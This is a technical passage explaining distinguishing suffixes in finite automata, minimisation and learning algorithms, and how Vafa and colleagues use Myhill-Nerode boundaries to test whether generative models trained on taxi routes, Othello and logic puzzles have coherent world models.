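Edward Moore's 1956 algorithm gets the same result by sorting states into groups instead of marking pairs. It starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. In each round, it gives every state a tag that lists the state's current group and the group that each token leads to. States with the same tag stay together, and the others separate. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (Bassino, David and Nicaud, 2009) explains that two states are in the same group after round h exactly when no suffix of up to h tokens separates them. These are the pairs that the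 table-filling algorithm has left unmarked.

In the two-column game, two boards are in the same group after round h if each column has the same amount of room on both, counting only up to h disks. The boards (0, 0) and (1, 0) are still in the same group after round 2, because column 1 has room for at least two disks on both, but round 3 separates them.

Working with groups is faster. For n states and k tokens, *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) gives a time of O(kn) for one round of Moore's algorithm. There may be almost n rounds, so the worst case is O(kn²). Table filling also takes quadratic time, and it needs quadratic memory. John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm takes O(kn log n), which Berstel and colleagues call the best known bound for the general case.

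Hopcroft's algorithm uses one group of states at a time to split the others. For each token, it separates the states that the token sends into that group from those it sends elsewhere. If a group it has already used later splits in two, the algorithm saves time by using only the smaller part, because the larger part would then lead to no further splits. Each time the algorithm uses another group containing a given state, that group is at most half as large as the last one, so this can happen only about log₂ n times per state.

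The automaton for Manhattan's street map has about 21 million states, which make about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. At one byte per pair, the table would fill 220 terabytes. By contrast, n log₂ n is about half a billion, which an ordinary computer can handle.

Hopcroft's algorithm does not process suffixes in order of length, so it finds the right groups but not necessarily the shortest suffixes. In *Minimal Separating Sequences for All Pairs of States in O(m log n)*, where m is the number of transitions, Smetsers, Moerman and Jansen (2018) extended the algorithm to find those too. They call a sequence that separates two states minimal if no shorter sequence separates them. This is stricter than the condition that Vafa and colleagues use, which requires only that no shorter beginning of the same sequence separates the states.

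Moore's algorithm is usually much faster than its worst case. Bassino and colleagues proved that it takes O(n log n) time on average over all automata of a given size in which every state is reachable. However, a random automaton accepts in about half its states, while the automata for games and maps have only one rejecting state. We can therefore infer little from the average about the length of the distinguishing suffixes in a particular game or city.

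### How long the shortest suffix can be

In a minimal DFA with n states, at least one accepting and one rejecting, every pair of states has a distinguishing suffix of at most n − 2 tokens. The bound follows from counting the groups in Moore's algorithm.

After round 0 there are two groups. If a round splits no group, no later round can split one, because the tags depend only on the current groups and would be the same. So every round adds at least one group until splitting stops. After h such rounds there are at least h + 2 groups. There can't be more groups than the n states, so h + 2 ≤ n, and splitting ends by round n − 2. In a minimal DFA, every state is then in its own group, so suffixes of up to n − 2 tokens are enough to separate every pair of states.

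Some automata with n states need a distinguishing suffix of the maximum length, n − 2 tokens. One example is a game with a single column that holds n − 2 disks and a single token that drops a disk. The column can contain from 0 to n − 2 disks, which gives n − 1 accepting states, and the reject state brings the total to n. An empty column has room for n − 2 more disks and a column with one disk has room for n − 3, so the shortest suffix that separates them has n − 2 tokens. Moore's algorithm splits off only one state per round here. Berstel and colleagues call automata of this kind "slow".

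Most worlds are far from this limit. For the two-column game, the bound is 15 tokens, but the longest suffix in the completed table has only 3. For cumulative Connect-4 with seven columns and six rows, the bound is 823,542, but the true maximum is 6 because a difference in any column shows up by the time the column is full.

In Manhattan, the length of a minimal distinguishing sequence can depend on distance. Suppose two taxis are at the same intersection but have different destinations. The same streets are open to both, so only the end token, which is legal only at a taxi's own destination, can separate them. If the nearer destination is 40 blocks away, the shortest distinguishing suffix has 41 tokens, made up of the 40 directions that lead there and the end token.

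### The boundary of a pair of states

One suffix is enough to show that two states differ, but a model might allow and forbid the right tokens along that suffix and go wrong along another. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of suffixes. For an ordered pair of states, the Myhill-Nerode boundary is the set of all minimal distinguishing sequences that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second:

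boundary(q₁, q₂) = { a₁…aₖ ∈ L(q₁) \ L(q₂) : a₁…aⱼ ∈ L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂) whenever 1 ≤ j < k }

The backslash means "but not in", and the condition after the colon puts every proper beginning of the sequence in the interior.

We can list the boundary by following both states at once. Start with the pair (q₁, q₂) and try each token:

- If the token is legal from both states, move to the pair of next states and continue from there.
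- If it is legal only from the first state, add the sequence so far, including this token, to boundary(q₁, q₂).
- If it is legal only from the second state, add the sequence to boundary(q₂, q₁).
- If it is illegal from both, stop there.

The search can also stop whenever both sides reach the same state, because no suffix can separate them after that.

From (1, 1) and (2, 0), both tokens are legal on both sides. Token 1 leads to the pair (2, 1) and (3, 0). Another 1 is legal only from (2, 1), so 11 goes into the boundary of (1, 1) against (2, 0). A 2 leads instead to (2, 2) and (3, 1), where a 1 is again legal only on the first side, which adds 121. A second 2 leads to (2, 3) and (3, 2). Here a 1 is legal only on the first side and a 2 only on the second, so 1221 goes into one boundary and 1222 into the other. Starting with a 2 gives the remaining sequences:

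| Legal from | Illegal from | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121, 2211 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 222, 1222, 2122, 2212 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 20 sequences of 3 to 6 tokens, such as 111 and 222111 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | none |

The boundary depends on the order of the two states. The last boundary in the table is empty, even though the two states are different, because every suffix that is legal from (1, 0) is also legal from (0, 0). One of the two boundaries is also empty for each of the 84 pairs whose distinguishing suffixes are all legal from the same state. A score that divides by the size of the boundary is undefined when the boundary is empty.

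The sequences 222111 and 111 both distinguish the empty board from (1, 0), and 111 is the shortest sequence that does. Although 222111 is twice as long, it is also minimal because none of its shorter prefixes separates the two boards, which differ only in whether column 1 has room for three more disks.

Boundaries can be too large to list. On the board with seven columns and six rows, the shortest suffix that distinguishes the empty board from a board with one disk in column 1 is six 1s. But the boundary also contains every complete game that ends with a disk in column 1, and there are about 2 × 10³⁰ of these.

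A boundary can be infinite in a world with loops. Suppose token a leads from each of two states back to itself, and token b is legal only from the first. Then b, ab, aab and so on are all minimal distinguishing sequences. On a street map, two taxis may be able to circle a block any number of times before reaching the corner where their legal turns differ.

For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues limit the search to five tokens. For each pair of states, they consider all continuations of that length and keep the minimal suffixes that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second. An average of 2.15 streets leave each intersection, so a typical state has only about 50 such continuations. They report similar results for longer continuations.

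A five-token cutoff would be too short to distinguish two taxis at the same intersection with distant destinations, so their boundary would appear to be empty. But only about one in 4,600 randomly chosen pairs of states shares an intersection, so the cutoff has little effect on the average score. It does mean that the scores provide almost no information about whether a model keeps track of the destination over a long ride.

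### One pair, all pairs and every state at once

Engineers used distinguishing sequences to check whether a device or communication protocol follows its specification long before anyone applied them to language models. They usually describe the specification as a finite-state machine that gives an output for each input. A game can be described the same way, with tokens as inputs and "accepted" or "rejected" as outputs. The two-column game then has 16 states rather than 17, because a full board and the reject state both reject every further token.

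In this field, a separating sequence, like a distinguishing suffix, makes two particular states give different outputs. According to *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019), such a sequence can be found in polynomial time, and its length grows at most linearly with the number of states.

A characterising set contains enough sequences to separate every pair of states. For the two-column game, {111, 222} is such a set, because the number of 1s the machine accepts gives the room left in column 1, and the number of 2s gives the room left in column 2. Every minimal machine has a characterising set, and *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) notes that an algorithm can find one in low-order polynomial time. Finding the smallest one is much harder. Turker, Hierons and Jourdan (2021), in *Minimizing characterizing sets*, proved that deciding whether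 a machine has a characterising set of a given size is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

Engineers use the term "distinguishing sequence" more narrowly, for a single experiment that identifies the machine's starting state, whichever state that is. The sequence is *preset* if all the inputs are fixed in advance, and *adaptive* if the tester chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs, which makes it a decision tree.

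In *Testing finite-state machines*, Lee and Yannakakis (1994) showed that deciding whether a machine has a preset sequence is PSPACE-complete, and that for some machines the only such sequences are exponentially long. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the adaptive version. In lecture slides, Yannakakis (2006) wrote that deciding whether a machine has an adaptive sequence takes O(dn log n) time, for n states and d inputs, and that the sequence has length O(n²). He added that even a minimal machine may have no adaptive sequence.

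The two-column game has neither kind. If the experiment begins with token 1, all four boards with a full first column reject it and lead to the same reject state, so no later token can tell them apart. Beginning with token 2 causes the same problem for the boards with a full second column.

| What the tester wants | Does every minimal machine have it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix that separates one pair | Yes | Polynomial time, linear length |
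| A set that separates all pairs | Yes | Polynomial time, but PSPACE-complete to find the smallest |
| One adaptive test for the state | No | Polynomial time to decide, quadratic length |
| One preset sequence for the state | No | PSPACE-complete to decide, sometimes exponential length |

The test by Vafa and colleagues needs only suffixes that distinguish pairs of states. An engineer may have only one chance to identify the state of a physical device, because each input changes the state. A tester can give a generative model the same history again and try another suffix, so no single sequence has to distinguish all the states.

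### Chow's W-method and the number of states

The characterising set is the basis of the W-method, which Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, introduced for checking a whole machine against its specification. The tester has a specification with n states but cannot see inside the machine. The tester also assumes that the machine has at most m states, where m is at least n. Each test consists of three parts:

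1. a history that leads to one of the states in the specification
2. any sequence of up to m − n + 1 tokens
3. a sequence from the characterising set

The tester resets the machine before each test and compares its outputs with those in the specification. If they agree on every test, the machine is equivalent to the specification. The method can detect wrong outputs, as well as transitions that give the right output but lead to the wrong state. *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) calls the second kind a transfer error, and notes that the W-method is guaranteed to find all such errors only if the number of states is within the bound.

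The bound is needed for a reason similar to the one behind the n − 2 limit. If the machine passes, the characterising set separates its states into at least n groups. But the machine may have up to m states, so some groups may contain states that behave differently later. Putting one more token in front of the sequences in the set splits at least one group, unless no group can be split further. Since there are at most m groups, m − n extra tokens are enough. The one remaining token in the second part checks where each transition leads.

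Without a bound on m, a faulty machine's mistake can always lie beyond the longest test. Suppose a machine for the walk along a line of five positions follows the rules for 1,000 steps and then allows a step off the end. Its hidden counter gives it thousands of states. A test suite designed for up to 20 states uses sequences of fewer than 30 tokens, so the machine passes every test. In a tutorial on software testing, Peleska (2008) gives a counter overflow as an example of such a hidden condition. He adds that hardware limits make every real system finite, but that the limit is far too large to be of practical use.

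Allowing for even a modest number of extra states requires many more tests. For the two-column game, with 16 states, two tokens and two sequences in the characterising set, the method needs at most 96 tests if the machine has no extra states. If it may have ten extra states, the maximum rises to 131,040, and each further state roughly doubles it. No one has a useful bound on the number of states in a trained neural network, which limits what passing the tests can prove.

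### Finding the suffixes through queries

All these constructions start from a known automaton. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that a learner can find both the automaton and its distinguishing suffixes with an algorithm called L*, which uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given sequence is in the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a DFA, and the teacher either confirms that the DFA is correct or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the DFA classifies wrongly.

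L* can query illegal sequences as well as legal ones, and a teacher corrects its mistakes, so Gold's result about learning from legal sequences alone does not apply here.

L* records the answers in an observation table whose rows are histories and whose columns are suffixes. Each entry shows whether the history followed by the suffix is legal. If two histories have different rows, some column distinguishes them, so they are in different Nerode classes. Histories with the same row may still be in different classes. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the columns as "test words" that define an approximation of Nerode's relation, in which only these words count as suffixes.

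To propose a DFA, L* treats each distinct row as a state. For every history that represents a state, the table also has a row for that history with each possible token added, which shows where the transition on that token leads. If one of these rows matches no existing state, L* makes it a new state. If two histories have the same row but adding the same token to both gives different rows, L* adds a column that separates the two histories.

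For the two-column game, L* starts with a table containing only the empty history and the empty suffix. The histories 1 and 2 are legal, like the empty history, so all three have the same row. L* therefore proposes a one-state DFA that accepts every history. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 1111, which is illegal.

L* can locate the error in the proposed DFA by replacing longer and longer prefixes of the counterexample with the history that represents the same state in that DFA. The DFA treats 1 as equivalent to the empty history, so L* removes the first 1 from 1111 and checks whether 111 is legal. It is, but 1111 is not, so the suffix 111 distinguishes the empty history from 1. L* adds this suffix as a new column.

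This works for any counterexample because the answer is correct when nothing is replaced, and is the proposed DFA's wrong answer when the whole sequence is replaced. The answer must therefore change somewhere in between, and the rest of the sequence after that point is a suffix that distinguishes two histories the DFA had merged. Angluin's original version added every prefix of the counterexample as a row, but many later versions look for a single suffix.

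The new DFA still accepts 1111, so the teacher can return the same counterexample again. This time it yields the suffix 11, and after that the suffix 1. The table then separates five states:

| History | Empty suffix | 111 | 11 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| 1 | legal | illegal | legal | legal |
| 11 | legal | illegal | illegal | legal |
| 111 | legal | illegal | illegal | illegal |
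| 1111 | illegal | illegal | illegal | illegal |

At this point the DFA tracks column 1 correctly and ignores column 2. The counterexample 2222 then leads in the same way to the suffixes 222, 22 and 2. Once the table has seven columns, L* has found all 17 states. It never needs more than 17 proposals for this game, because every counterexample adds at least one state.

### Extracting automata from neural networks

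A trained network can take the place of the teacher. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used recurrent networks this way. These networks process a sequence one token at a time and update a vector of numbers at each step, and theirs classified whole sequences as accepted or rejected. The researchers could answer a membership query by running the network on the sequence, but equivalence queries were hard because no one can check a network against a DFA on infinitely many sequences.

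Their approximate answer uses distinguishing suffixes. They divide the possible vectors into regions and treat each region as one state of a rough automaton, starting with a single region. Suppose two histories end in the same region but lead to different states of the DFA that L* has proposed. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so some suffix distinguishes those two states. Weiss and colleagues add this suffix to both histories and run the network on the results. If the network's output differs from the DFA's on either sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. If the network's output matches the DFA's on both sequences, the network itself distinguishes the histories, so they split the region and continue the search.

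The method recovered the correct DFA from networks trained on seven simple, standard benchmark languages, taking under two seconds for each. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on in 36.

The method also found mistakes in networks that seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The method quickly found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network, trained to recognise balanced brackets, also had perfect accuracy on its training data. After each counterexample, L* could handle one more level of nesting, until the search found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. These networks were small by current standards, but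 they had the same problem that Vafa and colleagues later found in transformers.

For the email network, L* had produced a DFA with 134 states when it reached the time limit, and this DFA was barely better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could describe what the network had learned. L* also has no tolerance for noise, because it treats every difference between two answers as proof of a new state. If a network makes many scattered errors, L* builds a huge automaton. Even when the search finishes before the time limit, that does not prove that the DFA is equivalent to the network. In one experiment, the search accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

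*L\*LM* (2024) applies the idea to large language models. A language model receives a description of a task and answers membership queries about it. Because the aim is to extract the automaton for the task rather than to test the model, a wrong answer does more harm. If the description does not cover a sequence, the model may make up a label, and L* could then add a suffix that distinguishes nothing in the real task.

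Language models normally give probabilities for the next token rather than accepting or rejecting a whole sequence. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) and *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) therefore present methods for learning automata whose states carry probabilities. This requires a new definition of when two histories are equivalent, because two histories seldom lead to exactly the same probabilities.

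## How the sequences become a test of a generative model

Vafa and colleagues keep the original definition of equivalence by turning each of a model's probabilities into a yes or a no. They then compare the boundary these answers imply with the true one.

### Which suffixes a model allows

The simplest rule, that a model allows any token with a probability above zero, doesn't work for trained networks because they would all allow every sequence. Their last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each token's raw score and divides by the total, so every token gets a positive probability, however small.

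The test therefore needs an acceptance threshold, ε. Write P(a | s) for the probability that the model gives to token a after the history s. The set of suffixes that the model allows after s is then:

Lᴹ(s) = { a₁…aₖ : P(aⱼ | sa₁…aⱼ₋₁) > ε for every j from 1 to k }

The M distinguishes the model's set from the true set L(q). The true set depends on a state, but the model's depends on a history, because it may differ between two histories that reach the same state.

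The threshold applies to each token separately. A ride of 50 turns, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the model allows it because each turn's probability is far above the threshold. A threshold on the total probability would rule out most long rides, legal or not.

Vafa and colleagues set ε to 0.01 for their main results and also tried two other rules. Under the top-k rule, the model allows its k highest-ranked tokens. Under the top-p rule, it allows the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The top-k rule suits worlds where the number of legal moves never changes. In the two-column game, no fixed k is right for every board, because one move is legal when one column is full and two are legal when neither is.

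Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ε ad hoc, and the scores do change with it. Their soundness test avoids the threshold by checking only the move that the model would play.

### The model's boundary, precision and recall

Take two histories s₁ and s₂ that reach the states q₁ and q₂. The boundary that the model implies for them has the same definition as the true one, with the model's sets in place of the automaton's:

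boundaryᴹ(s₁, s₂) = { x₁…xₖ ∈ Lᴹ(s₁) \ Lᴹ(s₂) : x₁…xⱼ ∈ Lᴹ(s₁) ∩ Lᴹ(s₂) whenever 1 ≤ j < k }

These are the minimal suffixes that the model allows after s₁ and forbids after s₂. Two ratios compare this boundary with the true one. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that also separates the two histories for the model:

recall = |boundary(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lᴹ(s₁) \ Lᴹ(s₂))| / |boundary(q₁, q₂)|

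Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that really does separate the two states:

precision = |boundaryᴹ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |boundaryᴹ(s₁, s₂)|

The bars stand for the number of sequences in a set. Neither ratio counts suffixes in the interior, so the many continuations that are legal from both states do not raise a model's score.

Recall doesn't require the model to separate the histories at the right token. Suppose a model of the two-column game is correct except that it forbids token 1 after the history 11, where column 1 has room for one more disk. The true boundary for 12 against 11 is 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121 and 2211. The model allows all six after 12 and forbids all six after 11, so its recall is 1, even though after 11 it rejects three of them at the first token instead of the last.

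Precision reveals the mistake. The model's boundary for the same histories is 1, 211, 2121 and 2211. The last three are correct, but the single token 1 is legal in both states, so precision is 3/4.

### One state or two

The tester can apply these ratios to pairs of histories that reach the same state q (the compression test) or different states (the distinction test).

In the compression test, no suffix can separate q from itself, so the true boundary is empty. Recall would be 0/0, and Vafa and colleagues report only precision. The set L(q) \ L(q) is also empty, so the numerator of precision is always 0. If the model's boundary contains any suffix, precision is therefore 0. If it contains none, precision is 0/0, which Vafa and colleagues count as 1 because an empty boundary is correct. Each pair of histories thus scores 0 or 1, and the average is the share of pairs that pass.

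The paper reports both ratios for the distinction test. It states that two different states must have a true boundary, but the boundary can be empty in one of the two orders, as it is for (1, 0) against (0, 0). A tester has to skip such a pair or reverse the order.

Precision is undefined if the model's boundary is empty, meaning that the model allows no suffix after s₁ that it forbids after s₂. If the true boundary is not empty, recall is then 0, which still reveals the failure.

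### The procedure for Manhattan

Neither boundary can be listed in full on a large map, so Vafa and colleagues estimate them. The compression test has six steps:

1. Choose a state at random, which means a current intersection and a destination.
2. Choose a route length at random, short enough that the whole ride can still finish in under 100 moves. Take two random walks of that length backwards from the intersection. Read forwards, they give two different routes to the same place.
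3. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01.
4. Give the model the second history followed by each continuation, and check that every token again has a probability above 0.01.
5. Score the pair 1 if all 30 continuations pass and 0 if any fails.
6. Average over the pairs of histories for each state, then over the states.

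Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas ran the original code and report in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that each continuation ends when the model produces the end token or the whole sequence reaches 128 tokens. The check in step 4 includes the end token, so a model fails if it would end the ride after one route but not after the other.

The distinction test starts from two different states:

1. Choose two different states at random, and a history that reaches each of them.
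2. Approximate the true boundary by its suffixes of up to five tokens.
3. Compute recall as the share of these suffixes that the model allows after the first history and forbids after the second.
4. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history. If the model forbids one of them after the second history, cut it off at the first forbidden token and add it to the model's boundary.
5. Compute precision as the share of the suffixes from step 4 that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second.
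6. Average over 1,000 pairs of states.

The two tests therefore use continuations of different lengths. Recall depends on at most five tokens, while a compression pair has to pass the test for 30 continuations that can each last dozens of moves.

Vafa and colleagues also require the model to give every token of a sampled history a probability above the threshold. This excludes routes that are very unlikely under the model, and the model may make more errors on those routes.

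### Why sampling can only overstate compression

A pair fails if the model allows even one suffix after one history and forbids it after the other. A sample of thirty suffixes can miss such a failure, so the estimate for a pair can be 1 when the true value is 0, but never the reverse. On average, the sampled score is therefore at least as high as the true one.

The size of the error depends on how often the model generates a suffix that would reveal the difference. If each of 30 continuations does so with probability r, a faulty pair passes with probability (1 − r)³⁰. For r = 10 percent, this is about 4 percent. For r = 1 percent, it is 74 percent, so the test would miss most pairs with a fault that rare. For the taxi model trained on shortest paths, Vafa and colleagues got a compression precision of 0.14 with 10 samples, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. Precision fell with more samples, as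 expected, but the differences are no larger than the sampling error.

The procedure also checks each pair in only one direction. Suppose a model of the two-column game is correct except that it forbids token 1 after 12. If the tester samples continuations after 12, the model also allows all of them after 21, so the pair passes no matter how many are sampled. If the tester starts from 21, the suffix 1 exposes the fault. A model that allows too little after one history therefore passes whenever that history comes first. Testing both orders would catch this fault but double the computation.

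The estimate of distinction precision, by contrast, can err in either direction. The sample over-represents suffixes that the model generates often, while the formula counts every suffix in the boundary equally. The estimate is too high if the model's common suffixes are more accurate than its rare ones, and too low if they are less accurate.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a graded measure, the share of continuations that stay above 0.01 after the other route. If 2 percent of a model's continuations failed independently, it would score 98 percent on the graded measure and 55 percent on the strict one. Both measures are called compression precision, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

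### Othello, and language models without probabilities

For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues find two routes to the same place by walking backwards through the street map. For Othello, they simulate 1,000 random games instead. For the compression test, they choose a board that at least two different games reached and use the moves from two of those games as the two histories.

The number of possible games grows so fast that two random games rarely reach the same board once they have diverged for long, so nearly all the shared boards probably come from the opening. The test still covers later positions because the continuations run to the end of the game, but it gives little evidence of whether a model recognises two long histories as equivalent.

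The distinction test in Othello uses two different boards reached after the same number of moves, so a model can't tell them apart merely by counting moves. The test estimates the true boundary from 30 random legal continuations that run to the end of the game, instead of listing every continuation of five tokens. The threshold is again 0.01.

Large language models were harder to test because Vafa and colleagues could not get token probabilities for them. They used a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats. Each token is a whole statement, such as "C is in seat 2". The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if at least one of those arrangements fits it.

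Different statements can lead to the same state here too. "C is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from B" each leave the same two arrangements, with A and B at opposite ends. The statement "A is in seat 2" is illegal after both.

Vafa and colleagues test whether a model allows a statement by prompting it with the earlier statements and the candidate. The model reasons in words, then writes its verdict after the keyword "Answer:" so that a program can read it. They always take the model's highest-ranked token, so the same prompt should lead to the same verdict and the test needs no threshold.

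For compression, they test 100 states. They fix each state with up to two random statements, then build two lists of statements that both narrow the possibilities to exactly that state. They then try five continuations, about half drawn from the legal statements and the rest from all statements. A model fails if it accepts any of the five after one list but rejects it after the other. This score is probably more generous than the one for maps, because a model has only five chances to fail instead of 30.

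The distinction test takes five statements from the true boundary, which is small enough to compute exactly, and measures recall. It leaves out precision because estimating the model's own boundary would take too many prompts. Each prompt tests only one further statement because sampling long continuations was too expensive when each answer involved a chain of reasoning.

### Three flawed models of the two-column game

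Three simple models show how the scores separate different faults. The true boundary for 12 against 11 consists of the six suffixes listed above, and the boundary for 11 against 12 consists of 222, 1222, 2122 and 2212.

The first model gives each token probability one half after every history, so it allows every continuation. Because it treats all histories alike, it has a perfect compression precision of 1 and a distinction recall of 0, even though it has learned nothing about the game.

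The second model tracks column 1 correctly but always allows token 2. It counts 1s and ignores the order of moves, so it also has perfect compression. Each of the six suffixes in the boundary for 12 against 11 contains two 1s. Column 1 has room for two more disks after 12 but only one after 11, so the model allows all six suffixes after 12 and forbids them after 11, which gives a recall of 1.

In the reverse order, all four suffixes in the boundary contain three 2s. The model allows them after both histories because it places no limit on 2s, so recall is 0. A tester who checked only the first order would conclude that the model distinguishes the two boards perfectly. Average recall over all 156 ordered pairs of states with a non-empty boundary is exactly one half, because the model tracks only one of two symmetrical columns.

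The third model never repeats the last token. After 12 it allows only a 1, and after 21 it allows only a 2. The suffix 1 therefore separates two histories that reach the same state, and the model fails the compression test at length one. From an empty board it can generate only the games 121212 and 212121, which are both legal, so checking its games for illegal moves would not reveal the failure.

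| Model | Compression precision, 12 and 21 | Recall, 12 against 11 | Recall, 11 against 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracks only column 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never repeats a token | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Follows the rules exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The recall of 1/6 in the third row is a coincidence. The model allows 121 after 12 because the tokens alternate, and forbids it after 11 because the 1 repeats. The suffix is in the true boundary, but the model does not count disks. Recall above zero can therefore come from a rule unrelated to the state.

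The first two models would get perfect scores if compression were the only test. Compression also can't detect a fault in a state that only one history reaches. For example, a model that forbids token 1 after the history 1, and is otherwise correct, passes every compression test. No other history reaches (1, 0), and the compared histories have at least two tokens, so no continuation reaches the fault. The distinction test detects it. For the history 1 against 12, the model forbids four of the ten suffixes in the true boundary, so its recall is 0.6.

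Testing distinction alone isn't enough either, because two random states of a large map usually differ within a few moves. A model can separate them correctly and still predict different valid continuations after two routes to the same corner. The taxi model trained on random walks, for example, scored at least 99 percent on both distinction measures but only 50 percent on compression.

Some later work still uses compression alone. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, compared training methods on the taxi data by compression score but gave no distinction scores. A training run by Beckmann and colleagues shows the risk. After 200 of 300,000 updates, their model scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8 percent of the rides it generated stayed on the street map. It had learned almost nothing, but it often made the same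 mistakes after both routes. The finished model scored only slightly higher, at 0.484, with 95 percent of its rides on the map.

### The cost of long suffixes

The length of the continuations has a large effect on the compression score. In another experiment, Beckmann and colleagues kept two 12-move routes fixed at each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. When the destination was at most four moves away, the model's continuations had a median length of 17 moves and the compression score was 0.983. When it was at least 61 moves away, the median length was 85 and the score was 0.167. The model also made illegal moves more often on the longer rides, so length alone does not explain the lower score. But the score for a city does depend on how far apart the tester places taxis and destinations.

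Long suffixes cause a different problem when a tester wants to know how similar two states are, not only whether they differ. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, studied this in chess. They gave a language model the moves of a game, asked it to write out the resulting position, and compared that position with the true one by the sequences of moves that each permits. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in each position, so this comparison doesn't need a threshold.

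Their precision is the probability that a random sequence of k moves, legal from the predicted position, is also legal from the true one. Recall is the same probability with the two positions swapped. To generate a sequence, a program picks uniformly among the legal moves at each step. Unlike the boundary scores, these measures count sequences that are legal from both positions. Two positions that differ only by a missing king agree on more than 98 percent of squares, but the move sequences legal from each are very different.

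Let pₖ be the probability that a random sequence of k moves is legal in both positions. If a fixed share p of the moves is also legal in the other position at every step, then pₖ = pᵏ. The share varies in a real game, but if it never exceeds some number c below 1, pₖ is at most cᵏ and still falls exponentially.

A naive way to estimate pₖ is to generate N sequences and take the fraction that are legal in the other position. The standard error is √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N), or about √(pₖ/N) when pₖ is small. For the error to be no larger than pₖ, N must be at least about 1/pₖ = p⁻ᵏ, which grows exponentially with k. With p = 0.8, this means about 87 sequences for k = 20 and about 70,000 for k = 50. With fewer sequences, often none will be legal in both positions, and the estimate will be zero.

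The same fall makes it easy to detect that two states differ. With p = 0.8, almost 99 percent of random 20-move sequences become illegal in the other position, so a few samples are enough. Measuring the small overlap that remains takes many more.

To reduce it, Harang and colleagues estimate one step at a time. Let vᵢ be the probability that a sequence which has been legal in both positions for i − 1 moves is still legal in both after one more. Then:

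pₖ = v₁ · v₂ · … · vₖ

Their algorithm keeps a list of sequences with weights, and begins with an empty sequence of weight 1. At each step it does the following:

1. Extend every sequence on the list by each legal move from the first position, and divide its weight equally among the extensions.
2. Remove the extensions that are illegal from the second position.
3. If more than N sequences remain, keep a random sample of N and rescale their weights.

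After k steps, the sum of the weights is the estimate of pₖ. The program works only on sequences that are still legal in both positions, so it doesn't have to find a long one by chance.

The two-column game is small enough to compute this exactly. This example starts from (1, 1) and compares it with (2, 0). Both single tokens are legal from both boards, so v₁ = 1. Of the four two-token suffixes, each with weight 1/4, only 11 is illegal from (2, 0), so v₂ = 3/4. At the third step, 12 and 21 each lose half their weight because a second 1 is illegal from (2, 0), while 22 can continue only with a 1, which is legal from both boards. This leaves a total weight of 1/2, down from 3/4, so v₃ = 2/3. Every fourth move that is legal from the first board is illegal from the second, so p₄ = 0.

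Harang and colleagues give the number of samples as O(k²(1 − p)²p), which is quadratic in the length rather than exponential. However, they limit the error differently for the two methods. For the naive method, they require the error to be no larger than pₖ. For the new one, they require only that the errors in the individual steps add up to less than a fixed amount. This is why their formula requires almost no samples when p is close to 0, where the overlap is hardest to measure relative to its size.

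Under the stricter standard, the new method still needs far fewer trials. If each vᵢ comes from N independent trials, its relative variance is (1 − p)/(pN), and the relative variances of the k factors approximately add, so about k(1 − p)/p trials per step are enough, or k²(1 − p)/p in total. For p = 0.8 and k = 50, this is about 625 single-move trials, compared with 70,000 whole sequences. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because many sequences on the list share their early moves and are not independent.

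Harang and colleagues compared two fixed chess positions with N = 500. The naive estimate became noisier as the sequences grew longer, while the step-by-step estimate stayed much more stable. They then applied the measure, using four-move sequences, to positions that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote out from 10,000 real games. The average probability that a sequence legal in the predicted position was also legal in the true one fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves of a game to 0.015 after 50.

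## What the test found in navigation, Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to networks they had trained on Manhattan taxi routes, to two existing Othello networks, and to eight large language models given the seating puzzles.

### Three kinds of taxi route

The Manhattan data come from records of taxi rides in the first three months of 2014, which the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission released. A record gives the pickup and drop-off points but not the route between them. Vafa and colleagues moved each point to the nearest of the 4,580 intersections on their map and worked out routes along its 9,846 streets. They built three training sets:

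- **Shortest paths.** Each ride follows the shortest route by distance.
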